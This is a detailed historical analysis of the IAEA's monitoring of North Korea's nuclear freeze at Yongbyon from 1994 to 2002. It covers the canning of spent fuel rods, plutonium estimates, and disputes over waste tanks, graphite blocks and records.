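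An inspection of this kind is weaker than a seal. A seal covers every minute since an inspector closed it, while an inspection covers only the minutes that the inspector spends in the room and whatever the operators cannot hide in the time between the warning and the knock on the door. Suppose that the operators were running some piece of equipment illicitly for a tenth of the time and could not conceal it within an hour. One visit at a random moment would have a one in ten chance of catching them. If *f* is the share of time in which the activity is going on, the chance that *n* such visits all miss it is

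(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each visit has a one-in-ten chance of catching an activity (*f* = 0.1), ten visits would all miss it 35 per cent of the time, and thirty visits 4 per cent. Frequent visits are therefore good at detecting long activities, such as a campaign to reprocess a whole core, but poor at detecting a few extra hours' use of one machine, particularly if the operators can switch it off when they are told by telephone that inspectors are coming. In his 1996 report, which the UN Security Council circulated, Blix described these inspections as an interim measure until the two sides agreed on installing seals, cameras or other devices. They did not agree on procedures for the visits until June 1996, a year and a half after the freeze began.

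In March 1994 inspectors had discovered a second reprocessing line, half-built. They needed dated photographs of it so that they could notice any later work. North Korea agreed to this in January 1995, but the operators objected. It agreed again in September, but the operators raised new objections, and in December the inspectors still had no pictures. The two sides confirmed the agreement once more in January 1996. For at least the first year, then, the IAEA relied on inspectors at the site, not photographs, for its assurance that nobody was working on the new line. By 1998, according to GAO, the IAEA had established an initial photographic baseline at the frozen facilities.

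The 50 MWe reactor at Yongbyon and the 200 MWe reactor at Taechon were unfinished and had never held fuel, so there was no nuclear material in them to count and little worth sealing. Inspectors photographed each building at the start, then returned a few times a year to take new photographs and compare them with the old ones. If North Korea had resumed work the day after a visit, the IAEA might not have seen the result for several months. That delay would have mattered most at the 50 MWe reactor, if it really was close to completion. But the next photographs would have shown the work, because workers cannot install a reactor's core and machinery and then make the building look as it did before. The Carnegie Endowment and Nautilus Institute found that no further construction took place at either reactor between 1994 and 2002. The photographs could not show whether North Korea had made components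 for these reactors and stored them elsewhere.

### Staff and equipment

The IAEA monitored the freeze with very few inspectors. According to Moon, two or three were at Yongbyon at any time, while Blix's 1996 report put the number at three or four during the canning of the spent fuel. According to an IAEA account from January 2003, inspectors towards the end of the freeze worked in pairs on missions of about two weeks, three times a year, and lived in a simple guesthouse. They normally visited more than one facility a day and told the North Koreans the evening before where they would go. They also made surprise inspections within an hour. Yousry Abushady, who headed the IAEA unit responsible for North Korea, said that their hosts treated them with respect and that they never feared for their safety.

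The IAEA cared about apparently minor paperwork because visa delays could have interrupted its continuous presence. Filling two places all year with two-week missions takes 52 trips, or 17 to 18 inspectors making three trips each. A state under safeguards has to accept each inspector by name, a step called designation, and then issue a visa. North Korea accepted ten more designations in early 1995 and nine more in June 1996. The two sides also agreed that the IAEA would announce inspectors two weeks ahead so that visas would arrive in time.

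Because inspectors were continuously present, the cameras no longer ran out of tape, as they had before the freeze. At the end of the freeze, 15 cameras were providing 24-hour coverage. The equipment was analogue for most of the period. By August 2000 North Korea had agreed to let the IAEA replace it with digital systems, as the agency was doing worldwide. The change was probably incomplete in December 2002, since the departing inspectors brought home both video cards and tapes.

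### What the monitoring established

GAO's main finding, published in July 1998, was that "IAEA is confident that operations and construction at these facilities have been frozen." A senior State Department official had told GAO's auditors in November 1997 that monitoring the freeze presented "no real problem" in the short term.

GAO's statement is not fully independent of the IAEA's, because the auditors relied on IAEA documents and interviews with IAEA and American officials. They did not contact North Korea, and they do not describe any inspections of their own. American surveillance provided better corroboration. May and colleagues, writing in 2001 about what would happen if North Korea abandoned its agreements, noted that the United States would "as now" monitor reactor operations and the construction of facilities from outside. A restart of the 5 MWe reactor or renewed construction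 at Taechon would have had to escape this surveillance as well as the inspectors.

Confidence in the freeze was highest for the reactor, which had no fuel, and for the two building sites, where any progress would have been visible. Confidence was also high that North Korea was not reprocessing on a large scale, which would have required moving tons of spent fuel out of a pond that inspectors were watching and through a plant full of their seals. Confidence was lower about small activities inside the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea had refused some of the IAEA's measures, and about certain support buildings that inspectors could not enter regularly. American officials told GAO that they had no evidence of anything improper in those buildings.

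Kaluba Chitumbo, who headed the IAEA's safeguards operations for the region, explained in the agency's January 2003 account that inspectors had to see that the freeze was in place and, separately, to verify that North Korea was not diverting nuclear material such as spent fuel. The IAEA never treated the shutdown of the facilities as proof that no material had been diverted. The Yongbyon facilities were not operating, but the IAEA could not account for all the country's plutonium. By contrast, South Korea's power reactors ran every day under safeguards, and inspectors could check that their fuel was not being diverted.

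If nothing enters or leaves a facility, its material balance comes out even every year, but only against the opening stock that North Korea declared in 1992. Intact seals after 1994 therefore could not reveal any plutonium that North Korea had separated earlier and left out of that figure.

The members of the NPT took the same position at their review conference in 2000. As the IAEA reported that August, they noted with concern that the agency still could not verify North Korea's initial declaration and was "therefore unable to conclude that there had been no diversion". May and colleagues point out that the IAEA does not have to prove that a state has diverted material to find a violation, because the Board need only conclude that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

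The IAEA's Board had reported North Korea to the Security Council for non-compliance in April 1993, and the freeze did not end the non-compliance. In September 1996, after the five facilities had been shut and constantly monitored for nearly two years, the IAEA's General Conference again expressed concern over North Korea's "continuing non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement.

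## 1996 to 2000: putting 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal

The fuel that North Korea unloaded from the 5 MWe reactor in May and June 1994 was the most sensitive item in the freeze. By most estimates, it already held enough plutonium for several bombs, and North Korea needed only to dissolve the rods and separate the plutonium. Making the same amount again would have taken the reactor several years. The Agreed Framework forbade North Korea to reprocess the rods, but this type of fuel is normally reprocessed soon after discharge because it deteriorates quickly in water.

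### Corrosion in the pond

Each rod is a cylinder of uranium metal about 50 centimetres long and 3 centimetres across, inside a jacket, or cladding, of magnesium alloy. Magnesium absorbs few neutrons, which suits a reactor that runs on natural uranium, but water attacks it. Albright (1994), in *North Korea's Corroding Fuel*, explains how the damage proceeds. Some corrosion spreads evenly over the surface. The more serious kind starts in scratches and cracks and bores pits into the metal, and chlorides and sulphates in the water speed it up. Once a pit goes right through, caesium-137 and other radioactive elements leak into the pond, and water reaches the uranium:

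U + 2H₂O → UO₂ + 2H₂

The oxide cracks as it thickens, so fresh metal is always exposed. Hydrogen that cannot escape from under the cladding reacts with more of the uranium:

2U + 3H₂ → 2UH₃

Uranium hydride is a powder that can burn in air at room temperature, so a rod with a pinhole in its jacket can sit under water without burning and then catch fire when lifted out.

Operators can slow the corrosion by keeping the water pure, strongly alkaline (a pH of 11.5 to 12) and at about 15°C. In the summer of 1994 the water at Yongbyon was at about 30°C with a pH of about 11, and nobody was analysing its impurities in detail. Western operators had found that such fuel could stay in a pond for up to two years under the best conditions. Albright warned that North Korea might use the corrosion as an argument for reprocessing.

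The first official American delegation to Yongbyon saw the pond that November. Alvarez (2003), one of its members, describes a pond the size of a back-garden swimming pool, with surface algae and water so cloudy with corroded magnesium that the visitors could barely see several rods tumbled in their baskets. The filters had clogged and broken. The operators had added large amounts of sodium hydroxide to slow the corrosion, but Alvarez feared it was making pinholes in the cladding. Albright had also recommended sodium hydroxide, but in purified water.

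The two governments agreed in January 1995 on how to store the fuel. Alvarez, who prepared the project's budget that autumn, says that Congress funded it grudgingly, at a cost of about $20 million. Work did not start until April 1996, when the fuel had been in bad water for almost as long as it could have lasted in good water. According to Wolfsthal, much of the cladding and some of the uranium had broken loose from the rods.

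### How the canning worked

American contractors brought the equipment and North Korea supplied the labour. They first partitioned the pool to create an area of clean water, where operators could see the rods and handle them with remote tools. The water shielded the workers from radiation and kept air away from any hydride.

The teams brushed each rod in the clean water, rinsed it and put it in a stainless-steel canister that held about 20 rods. They closed the lid with a ring of about 20 bolts, then used a valve in the lid to replace the water with argon containing 2 per cent oxygen. Argon does not react with the fuel, and the oxygen was probably there to suppress hydride, which forms most readily in damp gas with no free oxygen. The 400 canisters went into racks in the same pond. Each had a number, and the IAEA and the US Department of Energy recorded how many rods it held.

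The IAEA then put seals on the racks. Before the canning, inspectors had relied on cameras to show that nobody was removing fuel from the pond. If a camera had failed, they would have had to count some 8,000 crumbling rods in murky water. Once the seals were on, inspectors could check that they were intact, and the cameras provided a separate record.

The canisters would also slow any North Korean attempt to remove the rods. Wolfsthal estimated that North Korean teams could safely open and empty at most 8 to 10 a day, so the whole stock would take 40 to 50 days. With the equipment in poor repair, it might take four times as long. He thought the teams were unlikely to ship the canisters unopened, since the tools for opening them were at the pond. He also noted that North Korean technicians had cut corners before when in a hurry.

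### What the inspectors measured

As the rods went into the canisters, the teams weighed each one and took a basic gamma reading. The reading showed that the rod had been in a reactor, and the weight showed that it was uranium metal, so a rod that passed both tests was almost certainly spent fuel. Weight alone would not have exposed a swap for one of Yongbyon's many fresh rods, which weighed much the same, and a gamma reading alone would not have exposed a lighter dummy with some radioactive material inside.

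Neither test showed how much plutonium the rod contained. That depends mainly on burnup, the heat each ton of fuel has produced. A rod with 400 megawatt-days per ton passes the same tests as one with 800. To tell them apart, inspectors would have had to analyse the gamma spectrum, in which each radioactive element has its own energies, or measure the plutonium by another method. The IAEA had planned to do this during the canning, when every rod would pass its instruments once. North Korea refused, saying such measurements were premature.

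GAO reports that measuring the rods later would cost more, because the canisters would have to be reopened, and that evidence would be lost. American officials said that plutonium could be measured whenever North Korea allowed it, but that some of the fission products that record a rod's history decay quickly. Caesium-134, which analysts often use to work out that history, has a half-life of about two years. About half of it had decayed when the canning began, and nearly seven-eighths by the time it ended.

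North Korea also made it harder for the Americans and the IAEA to record which basket each rod had come from. Wolfsthal, who went to Yongbyon for the Department of Energy, says in *Presentations by David Albright* (2000) that the North Koreans constantly tried to mix this up. The record of the rods' exact positions in the reactor had already been lost in 1994. Basket records could not have restored it, but they would have preserved some of the rods' grouping.

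### How much plutonium the rods held

Without a measurement, the plutonium has to be worked out from the reactor's heat. Albright gives the 1994 core as about 7,700 rods of 6.2 kilograms each, or 48 tons of uranium. In a reactor of this type, each megawatt-day of heat leaves about 0.9 grams of plutonium in the fuel, so

plutonium (kg) = tons of uranium × burnup × 0.0009

The uranium is well known. The burnup is not, because North Korea had not supplied the operating records that would establish it.

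| Burnup (megawatt-days per ton) | Plutonium per ton | Total in 48 tons | IAEA significant quantities (8 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.36 kg | 17 kg | 2.2 |
| 600 | 0.54 kg | 26 kg | 3.2 |
| 700 | 0.63 kg | 30 kg | 3.8 |
| 800 | 0.72 kg | 35 kg | 4.3 |

Albright's own totals are slightly lower at high burnups, 25 kilograms at 600 and 33 at 800, because reactors gain a little less plutonium per unit of heat as burnup rises. He treated burnups of 400 and 800 as the limits. A burnup of 400 would mean that the reactor had run worse than the evidence suggested. If North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989, a burnup of 800 would mean that the reactor had run at full power for about 85 per cent of the time afterwards, which he thought was probably not credible. He settled on 25 kilograms, give or take 8.

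Most published estimates of the plutonium in the rods lie between 25 and 30 kilograms. Wolfsthal uses that range, as does Hecker's *A First-Hand Look at North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2006). That much plutonium is three or four significant quantities, or enough for five or six weapons at 5 kilograms each. The range corresponds to a burnup of roughly 580 to 700 megawatt-days per tonne, and its top matches the 700 that Braun and colleagues cite for this fuel. Alvarez writes that about half of one per cent of the uranium would become plutonium in a year. This must be a mistake, because it would mean 240 kilograms a year and the reactor can make only about 6.

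The agreement between the published figures offers limited reassurance, because they all depend on estimates of how the reactor had run, and nobody had measured the fuel. Albright's estimate of the stock has a margin of error of 8 kilograms either way, which is one significant quantity, the amount whose loss the IAEA aims to detect.

### The last tenth and the damaged rods

The canning went quickly at first. The figures below come from the IAEA, except the January 1998 figure, which GAO got from American officials, and the final count, which comes from Wolfsthal.

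| Date | Share canned | Rods, out of about 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | work begins | 0 |
| March 1997 | about 60% | 4,800 |
| August 1997 | about 90% | 7,200 |
| End of January 1998 | about 95% | 7,600 |
| Late April 1998 | 97% | 7,760 |
| End of April 2000 | 99% | 7,924 |

The teams canned about 450 rods a month until August 1997, then about 70 a month over the next five months. The IAEA explained in August that the remaining rods were mainly in dry storage, where North Korea kept its damaged fuel. Alvarez dates the end of the work to October 1997, but several hundred rods still had to be canned then.

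The dry store was a pit under a thick concrete lid, in a room near the reactor. Alvarez says it held about 700 rods. Albright says it held about 600, half removed from the reactor between 1989 and early 1994 and half added during the main unloading. Albright's figure fits better with a total of 8,000. The store was a poor place for damaged fuel because the air was moist and the rods were a fire hazard.

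These rods were not necessarily all damaged. During the 1994 unloading, operators inspected the fuel in baskets of about 40 rods and sent a whole basket to dry storage if they saw one damaged rod. Eight baskets would account for all 300 rods added that year, so as few as eight of those rods may have been damaged.

The 300 older rods bear on the dispute over 1989, when the reactor shut down for at least 70 days and North Korea said it had removed only damaged rods. Alvarez's delegation concluded from the number of failed rods that the reactor must have shut down in its first five years for reasons other than refuelling. The older rods give that some support because they show that the reactor had trouble with its fuel, but they do not show that this trouble caused the long shutdown or that the operators removed nothing else during it. They could also help to reconstruct the reactor's history.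 According to GAO, the IAEA thought that certain rods discharged before 1994, presumably these, might hold critical evidence, and had warned in 1995 that delay would make measurements of them less accurate.

Most of the damaged rods ended up in canisters. By Albright's numbers, the pond held only about 7,400 rods, so at least 500 of the 7,924 must have come from the dry store.

### The pause of 1998

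On 28 April 1998 North Korea stopped the work, and the Department of Energy withdrew its staff. On 7 May North Korea threatened to "open and readjust" the frozen facilities. *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon* (Diamond, 1998) lists North Korea's complaints: the United States had not eased its economic sanctions, and the new reactors and fuel oil were late. By the end of May KEDO had delivered 130,000 of the 500,000 tons of oil due by October, and it was $47 million in debt.

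American officials played down the remaining work. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 14 May, 1998* (1998) summarised a briefing in which the State Department's spokesman said that the canning had been "essentially" complete since mid-March and only the pond clean-up was left. The IAEA put the uncanned share at 3 per cent, or about 240 rods. The two accounts may differ mainly over whether broken fuel counts as rods or as debris.

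In June North Korea told the IAEA that these rods were still corroding and that it could only can them or reprocess them. At a burnup of 600 megawatt-days per ton, the 240 rods would yield about 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, a tenth of a significant quantity. Reprocessing them would have added little to North Korea's plutonium stock, but it would have required starting up the Radiochemical Laboratory, which would have ended the freeze.

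Flake reports in *Potential Crisis with the Agreed Framework* that North Korea spoke of reprocessing some of the canned rods as well as the loose ones, saying that the canned rods were "leaking". Some canisters did leak, and American teams regularly returned to repair them. If a leak had become an accepted reason for reprocessing, North Korea could have used it for one canister after another.

Meanwhile, North Korea asked the IAEA to detach some seals at the Radiochemical Laboratory for maintenance. The work began on 27 May with inspectors watching. The IAEA did not allow North Korea to decontaminate the plant or to add or move solutions in its process system, because these steps could have affected the evidence of past reprocessing. North Korea linked the maintenance to the possibility of reprocessing the spent fuel rods. It also asked to move 8,000 fresh rods, a full core, into the reactor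 building, but the IAEA replied that this was incompatible with the freeze.

Together, these steps would have prepared both the laboratory and the reactor for a restart. But North Korea announced them in advance, presented them to the IAEA as requests and tied the canning to progress on the Agreed Framework, which looks more like bargaining than an attempt to break out. The outcome also suggests bargaining. Nuclear Engineering International reported that after talks in New York, North Korea agreed to resume sealing the rods, while the United States guaranteed 284,000 tons of oil for the year and considered a gift of 300,000 tons of food.

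The teams finished at the end of April 2000, having canned every rod they could retrieve from the pond. Broken pieces remained on the bottom, but according to Wolfsthal, the IAEA judged that there were too few to pose a significant proliferation risk. The final count was 76 rods short of 8,000, though 8,000 was a round number and the true shortfall is uncertain. If the 76 missing rods were all in those pieces, they held about a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium.

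### What stood behind the seals

The lack of a plutonium measurement did little to weaken the seals' protection against theft. If the fuel held 25 kilograms of plutonium, each canister had about 60 grams, and anyone who wanted 8 kilograms would have had to empty about 130 canisters. Across Albright's range of plutonium estimates, the number would be about 100 to 190. Nobody could have done that unnoticed with seals on the racks and cameras over the pond.

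The measurement mattered more if the seals came off. If inspectors later found that North Korea had dissolved the fuel, they would want to compare the plutonium it presented with the amount in the rods. Declarations of 20 and 30 kilograms would both fall within Albright's range, so inspectors could not have ruled out either, or detected a difference of one bomb's worth between the amounts North Korea had separated and declared. Even if the rods were still there, the IAEA had no gamma spectra to identify them individually.

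In August 2000, North Korea was still refusing the IAEA's requests to measure the plutonium. By then the only lasting solution was to send the fuel abroad, and Wolfsthal named Russia, China, Britain and the United States as possible destinations. But under the Agreed Framework, the transfer would start only when the key components of the first new reactor began to arrive, which he thought might not happen until 2007. Until then the canisters would stay at Yongbyon, close to the reprocessing plant.

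The rods were also becoming easier to move as their radioactivity declined. Alvarez quotes a rough 2003 calculation by the physicist Frank von Hippel that workers could by then have trucked them in barrels of water without receiving fatal doses. When North Korea removed the seals from the pond in December 2002, all the canned fuel was still there.

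## 1995 to 2002: what North Korea would not let inspectors check at Yongbyon

North Korea refused several checks throughout the freeze, including the plutonium measurement during the canning. It resisted most requests to take samples, install instruments or enter buildings it considered outside the freeze, usually arguing that these checks belonged to the later verification of its 1992 declaration.

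### The liquid waste tanks

Reprocessing leaves most of the fuel's radioactive residue in an acidic liquid, which the Radiochemical Laboratory stored in tanks. To confirm that nobody was moving or treating this liquid, the IAEA asked to fit the tanks with electromanometers, pressure gauges that would continuously measure the liquid's level and density.

Gauges of this kind usually compare the pressure at two fixed depths. If the two points are a distance *d* apart and their pressures differ by Δ*p*, the density of the liquid is

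ρ = Δ*p* / (*g d*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The pressure at the lower point then gives the depth of liquid above it. Inspectors need both figures. If operators drained a tenth of a tank holding waste of density 1.20 and topped it up with water, the level would return to its old mark, but the density would fall to 1.18. Replacing the waste with other waste of the same density would fool both readings, so the IAEA also wanted to take samples.

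According to GAO, the waste tanks connected to a complex system of pipes that inspectors could not reach, which limited the usefulness of seals. North Korea said the valves were closed, but the IAEA could not check this and feared that operators could use those or other valves and pumps to remove the waste or change its composition.

Different kinds of tampering would have destroyed different evidence. Removing liquid would have hidden how much fuel the plant had dissolved. Adding water would not have changed the isotopic mix, but pumping waste from one tank to another could have erased one of the discrepancies of 1992. Albright recalled that the plutonium in one tank had not matched the plutonium in another.

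Simulations by Jung and colleagues suggest that inspectors could still use waste from an undisturbed tank to estimate how heavily North Korea had irradiated each core. Starting from loose assumptions about irradiation, their method produced estimates that clustered around the true values for all five cores. When they gave it false figures, the estimates collected at the edge of the permitted range nearest the true value, which would alert inspectors to a false declaration. But their model assumes that every core contributed equally to the tank. This would be wrong if operators had drained part of the waste between two reprocessing campaigns, and inspectors might have no sign of it.

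North Korea argued that the tanks concerned its past activities and could wait. This was a reasonable reading of the Agreed Framework for samples, which would mainly have been used to test the 1992 declaration. The argument was much weaker for the gauges, because any new reprocessing would have sent more liquid to the tanks, and the IAEA's definition of the freeze required inspectors to observe movements of nuclear material or agree to another arrangement. However, the first gauge reading would also have shown how much waste the tanks held, which North Korea may not have wanted to disclose.

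The State Department repeatedly urged North Korea to accept the gauges, but North Korea did not agree. In August 1999 the IAEA reported that North Korea was still refusing monitoring equipment for the liquid waste and any sampling or measurement in the plant. The IAEA could not tell whether anyone had tampered with the tanks. Gauges installed in 1999 would not have revealed earlier tampering, because they could only have recorded changes from then on.

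### The mixer-settlers

The IAEA made more progress on the mixer-settlers, the separation machines that North Korea ran briefly each month. Inspectors watched these runs and made short-notice visits in between, but they could not be sure the machines stayed off the rest of the time.

If operators had secretly run the machines for one extra hour a day, inspectors would have needed about 54 visits at random times for a 90 per cent chance of catching them at least once.

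The IAEA therefore proposed sensors to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals, and a recorder to log each time the machines ran and for how long. In January 1996 North Korea agreed to let the IAEA demonstrate the equipment. GAO reported that the IAEA expected to install it in mid-1998. The IAEA then secured agreement to begin in October 1998, and the first part was in place by August 1999.

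The sensors could detect that a motor had turned, but not what was in the machine. In June 1998 North Korea asked to run a hydraulic test on the mixer-settlers. The IAEA discussed procedures but withheld approval until it could establish that the test would not remove or alter traces of earlier reprocessing. North Korea also refused to let the agency seal other parts of the process.

These sensors were less of a risk to North Korea than samples or waste gauges, because they recorded only what the motors did after installation. North Korea could also continue the monthly runs with the sensors in place.

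### Support buildings and an oil-fired boiler

Each frozen site also had workshops and other technical buildings. In November 1994 North Korea said that some of these now served other purposes, and the two sides left them outside the freeze. The IAEA understood that its inspectors could visit them from time to time to confirm the change of use. It could not seal the buildings because people were still using them, and it had no cameras in them.

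By 1997 the IAEA and North Korea disagreed about what they had settled. The IAEA reported that North Korea distinguished between buildings "directly related" to the nuclear programme, which it had agreed to freeze, and buildings "indirectly related" to it, which it had not. North Korea would consider individual requests to visit the indirectly related buildings, but did not accept that inspectors had a right to visit them. These buildings were at the 5 MWe reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory and the fuel fabrication plant.

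American officials told GAO that the IAEA was mainly worried about precedent. If North Korea could exclude a building by saying its purpose had changed, it could later use the same argument to keep inspectors out of more important places. The agency also had a practical reason to object, since inspectors who saw only the buildings they already monitored could not tell whether work had moved next door.

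On 3 April 1998, North Korea made a request that tested this dispute. It asked for arrangements to build a boiler burning heavy fuel oil at the site of the 5 MWe reactor. The boiler would provide steam for district heating and generate electricity, using turbines and generators already in buildings there. The plan would have put equipment at a frozen site back into use, but an oil-fired boiler makes no plutonium.

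The IAEA did not object, provided that its inspectors could visit the boiler house and related support buildings to confirm that their new use did not affect the freeze. North Korea accepted this condition on 22 May. But when the two sides met in Pyongyang on 24–26 June, North Korea was still denying inspectors access to technical buildings at all three sites.

The IAEA reported in August 2001 that inspectors had entered certain technical buildings after what it described as a long wait. Officials visited some support buildings at the reactor in August 2002. North Korea had kept these buildings largely closed for more than six years, so a visit could show what they contained that day but very little about what had happened in them before.

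### The request to move 8,000 fresh rods

In June 1998 North Korea also asked to move a full core of fresh fuel rods into the reactor building, and described the move as part of a maintenance plan for the 5 MWe reactor and its fuel.

The IAEA's definition of the freeze allowed nuclear material to be moved under observation, and inspectors could have watched every rod. But the agency replied that the transfer did not fit the purpose of the freeze and was not needed for maintenance. Natural uranium rods can be maintained away from a reactor, and having them next to it would remove a step in restarting it. Moving some 50 tons of fuel across the site would also be one of the earliest signs that North Korea intended to refuel, and the IAEA would have lost that warning by agreeing to the transfer.

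North Korea could test the freeze without breaking a seal by asking permission for work with a plausible civilian or technical purpose, as it did with the boiler and the rods. The IAEA accepted the boiler because it could check how the boiler was used, but rejected the rod transfer because no check would have undone its effect on the time needed to restart. The IAEA also continued to allow supervised maintenance, and inspectors watched North Korean staff carry it out at both the 5 MWe reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory as late as May to July 2002.

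### The missing graphite blocks

The IAEA wanted to monitor the graphite blocks that North Korea had already made for the 50 and 200 MWe reactors, because the country could use them to finish these reactors or build another elsewhere. Inspectors had never seen the blocks, so they could not seal them.

North Korea said in 1996 that it had stopped making such equipment in 1993. In January 1997 it accepted that the graphite for the 50 MWe reactor was subject to monitoring, and showed the IAEA about half the blocks the reactor needed. It said there were none for the 200 MWe reactor because it had stopped production in July 1993, when it began discussing light-water reactors with the United States.

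The construction schedule made it hard to accept that North Korea had only half a core of graphite blocks for the 50 MWe reactor. According to GAO, the US defence secretary told Congress in January 1995 that North Korea had been expected to finish that reactor the same year and the 200 MWe reactor in 1996. On that schedule, all the blocks for the smaller reactor should already have existed. North Korea may have been hiding blocks, or the reactor may have been further from completion than American officials thought. Wolfsthal's view that both reactors were years from completion fits the second explanation. The site director's claim that the 50 MWe reactor was within a year of completion is hard to reconcile with so little graphite.

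In January 1998 North Korea presented additional blocks. If it really had stopped production in July 1993, these blocks already existed when it made its first presentation a year earlier, so that presentation was incomplete. The IAEA had no way to know whether the second was complete.

The agency also wanted to sample the blocks. Ordinary industrial graphite contains impurities, especially boron, that absorb neutrons, and a reactor running on natural uranium has few neutrons to spare. A sample would have shown whether the blocks were pure enough for a reactor. If inspectors could not take samples, North Korea could in principle have shown them ordinary graphite and kept the reactor-grade blocks somewhere else. There is no evidence that it did so, but it was still refusing samples in August 2000, according to the IAEA, and had offered no proof that it had shown inspectors all its blocks.

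### Evidence that decayed

Some of the evidence about North Korea's nuclear past was disappearing without any tampering, most clearly in the spent fuel. Blix had told the IAEA's Board in November 1994 that North Korea needed to preserve "intact" all the information relevant to its 1992 declaration. The delay built into the Agreed Framework made this urgent.

Radioactive fission products decay at very different rates. The table uses standard half-lives to show how much of each isotope remained in fuel that left the reactor in mid-1994.

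| Isotope | Half-life | Left in April 1996, when canning began | Left in April 2000, when it ended | Left in December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium-144 | 0.8 years | 18% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Ruthenium-106 | 1.0 years | 27% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| Europium-154 | 8.6 years | 86% | 62% | 50% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 96% | 87% | 82% |

Caesium-137 builds up almost in proportion to the heat the fuel has produced and lasts for decades, so inspectors could still use it to estimate a rod's burnup long after the freeze. Short-lived isotopes help show when a rod was irradiated, because much of what forms early in its life decays before it leaves the reactor.

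This bears on whether the core unloaded in 1994 had been in place for eight years or five. If a rod produces its heat at a steady rate over *T* years, the share of an isotope that survives to the day of discharge is

(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

where λ is the isotope's decay constant, about 0.68 per year for ruthenium-106. The share is 18 per cent for eight years and 28 per cent for five. For the same total burnup, a five-year rod would therefore contain about 55 per cent more ruthenium-106 than an eight-year rod. The difference in caesium-137 would be only about 3 per cent.

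Because reactors do not run at constant power, an eight-year core that had run at its highest power in its last few years could look like a five-year one. The IAEA would therefore still have needed trustworthy operating records, but inspectors could have checked those records against the measurement. By the end of the canning, only about a fiftieth of the ruthenium remained, and its gamma rays would have been very difficult to distinguish from those of the caesium-137.

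Rods discharged earlier had lost more of their ruthenium-106. One discharged in 1989 had lost about 98 per cent by late 1995, before the canning began. GAO reported that it would eventually become impossible to work out the rods' history by non-destructive methods, which measure the radiation from intact fuel. Inspectors would then have to rely on destructive analysis, which would probably mean taking rods out of storage, shipping them abroad in shielded containers and cutting them up in a laboratory, at much greater cost.

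Destructive analysis can recover some of the information that gamma rays no longer provide. Caesium-134 decays into barium-134, which is stable. Jung and colleagues selected eight isotope ratios as the most informative for lightly irradiated fuel, and two of them compare barium-134 with other barium isotopes. A laboratory could in principle measure these ratios decades later. In their simulations of reprocessing waste, however, the ratios revealed burnup but gave almost no information about how long ago the fuel had left the reactor, which was what the IAEA most needed to know.

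### Records and other evidence

In a September 1995 technical paper, the IAEA set out what it needed North Korea to preserve. North Korea took the paper away to study, and the two sides did not discuss it in detail until January 1996. In June 1996 North Korea raised several objections, which Blix reported in a document circulated by the UN Security Council. North Korea called the requirements excessive and wanted to link them to progress on the Agreed Framework. It also said that existing monitoring helped to preserve information, which was true of the spent fuel but not of the waste tanks.

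North Korea was willing to discuss the facilities the IAEA was already monitoring or inspecting, but said the others would have to wait until "the time comes". The IAEA replied that these other sites were crucial. They included the suspected waste sites and the pilot plant that had made the reactor's first core. North Korea said it had dismantled this plant. A record of how many rods the plant produced could have helped the agency judge whether the reactor had received one core or two before 1994. The agency also noted that its requirements were the same as for any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

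North Korea's own paper, dated 27 June 1996, included some of the IAEA's points but proposed no way to preserve the information. That November, Blix told the Security Council that the IAEA could give no assurance that North Korea was preserving it. Two years later North Korea produced a revised list of documents, with titles, dates and short descriptions. The list covered only records, and the IAEA found its coverage of those incomplete.

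Inspectors did not gain access to the records until February 2000, when they began to identify, list and describe them. With this catalogue, they could tell if a logbook went missing, but it would be harder to detect a replacement with the same title and altered figures. The agency asked to seal the records, which would have placed little burden on North Korea and required no measurement of nuclear material. North Korea had rejected the request by August 2001.

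The timetable in the Agreed Framework explains North Korea's refusal to let its records be sealed less well than it explains the refusal to allow sampling. Sealing the records would only have kept anyone from changing them unnoticed, without requiring North Korea to answer questions about its past ahead of that timetable. North Korea may have feared that the IAEA would treat sealed records as a first step in verification, or it may have wanted to be able to alter them.

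### Two judgments on the risk

By 1998, the American government and its auditors at GAO agreed on most of the facts but drew different conclusions. GAO warned in a July 1998 report that delay was making verification more expensive and a definitive result less likely. It also warned that the Agreed Framework might collapse if the IAEA could not eventually verify North Korea's declaration with enough assurance.

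State Department and arms control officials replied that the monitoring problems were not central to the agreement and had not jeopardised it, since the nuclear programme remained frozen. They accepted that the main difficulty was North Korea's failure to preserve information. The senior State Department official who had seen no real problem in monitoring the freeze called this failure a long-term problem for the reactor project. The United States also had leverage, because North Korea would not receive the key reactor components until it had complied fully.

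The officials were right that none of these disputes had allowed the Yongbyon reactor to restart or large-scale reprocessing to resume. But the pressure they were counting on could not recover lost evidence. Even if North Korea agreed to cooperate fully in 2005, it could not restore the ruthenium-106 in its fuel or prove that nobody had touched the waste tanks since 1994. Washington would then have had to choose between stopping a half-built reactor project, perhaps over evidence that no longer existed, and accepting a less certain result. The officials had told North Korea that failing to preserve information might halt work on the project.

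In 1996 the US State Department told its delegates to the IAEA to remind North Korea that "full cooperation" included preserving information "by definition". GAO found no such definition in the Agreed Framework or the agreements that implemented it, and US officials conceded that the duty was only implicit. GAO did not see the full diplomatic record, because the State Department withheld eight cables and refused its request for monthly updates after November 1997.

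### Seventeen rounds of talks and a delayed reactor project

The IAEA and North Korea discussed these disputes in technical talks about twice a year, mostly in Pyongyang and Vienna. The IAEA counted 17 rounds, the last in November 2001, and concluded that they had made no progress on the key issues. The talks did settle practical matters such as inspectors' visas, communications with Vienna and the replacement of old cameras.

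North Korea repeatedly tied progress in the talks to progress on the light-water reactors. After the seventh round, in January 1997, the IAEA concluded that another meeting would be pointless until work began at the reactor site. KEDO, the consortium building the reactors, broke ground on 19 August 1997. The eighth round followed in October but made no progress on the outstanding issues.

North Korea made more concessions when the main construction work on the reactors started in February 2000. Inspectors saw the records that month, and within about 18 months they had also entered some of the disputed buildings. The timing suggests that North Korea was rewarding progress on the reactors, but it still kept the waste tanks, the plutonium measurement and the graphite samples off limits.

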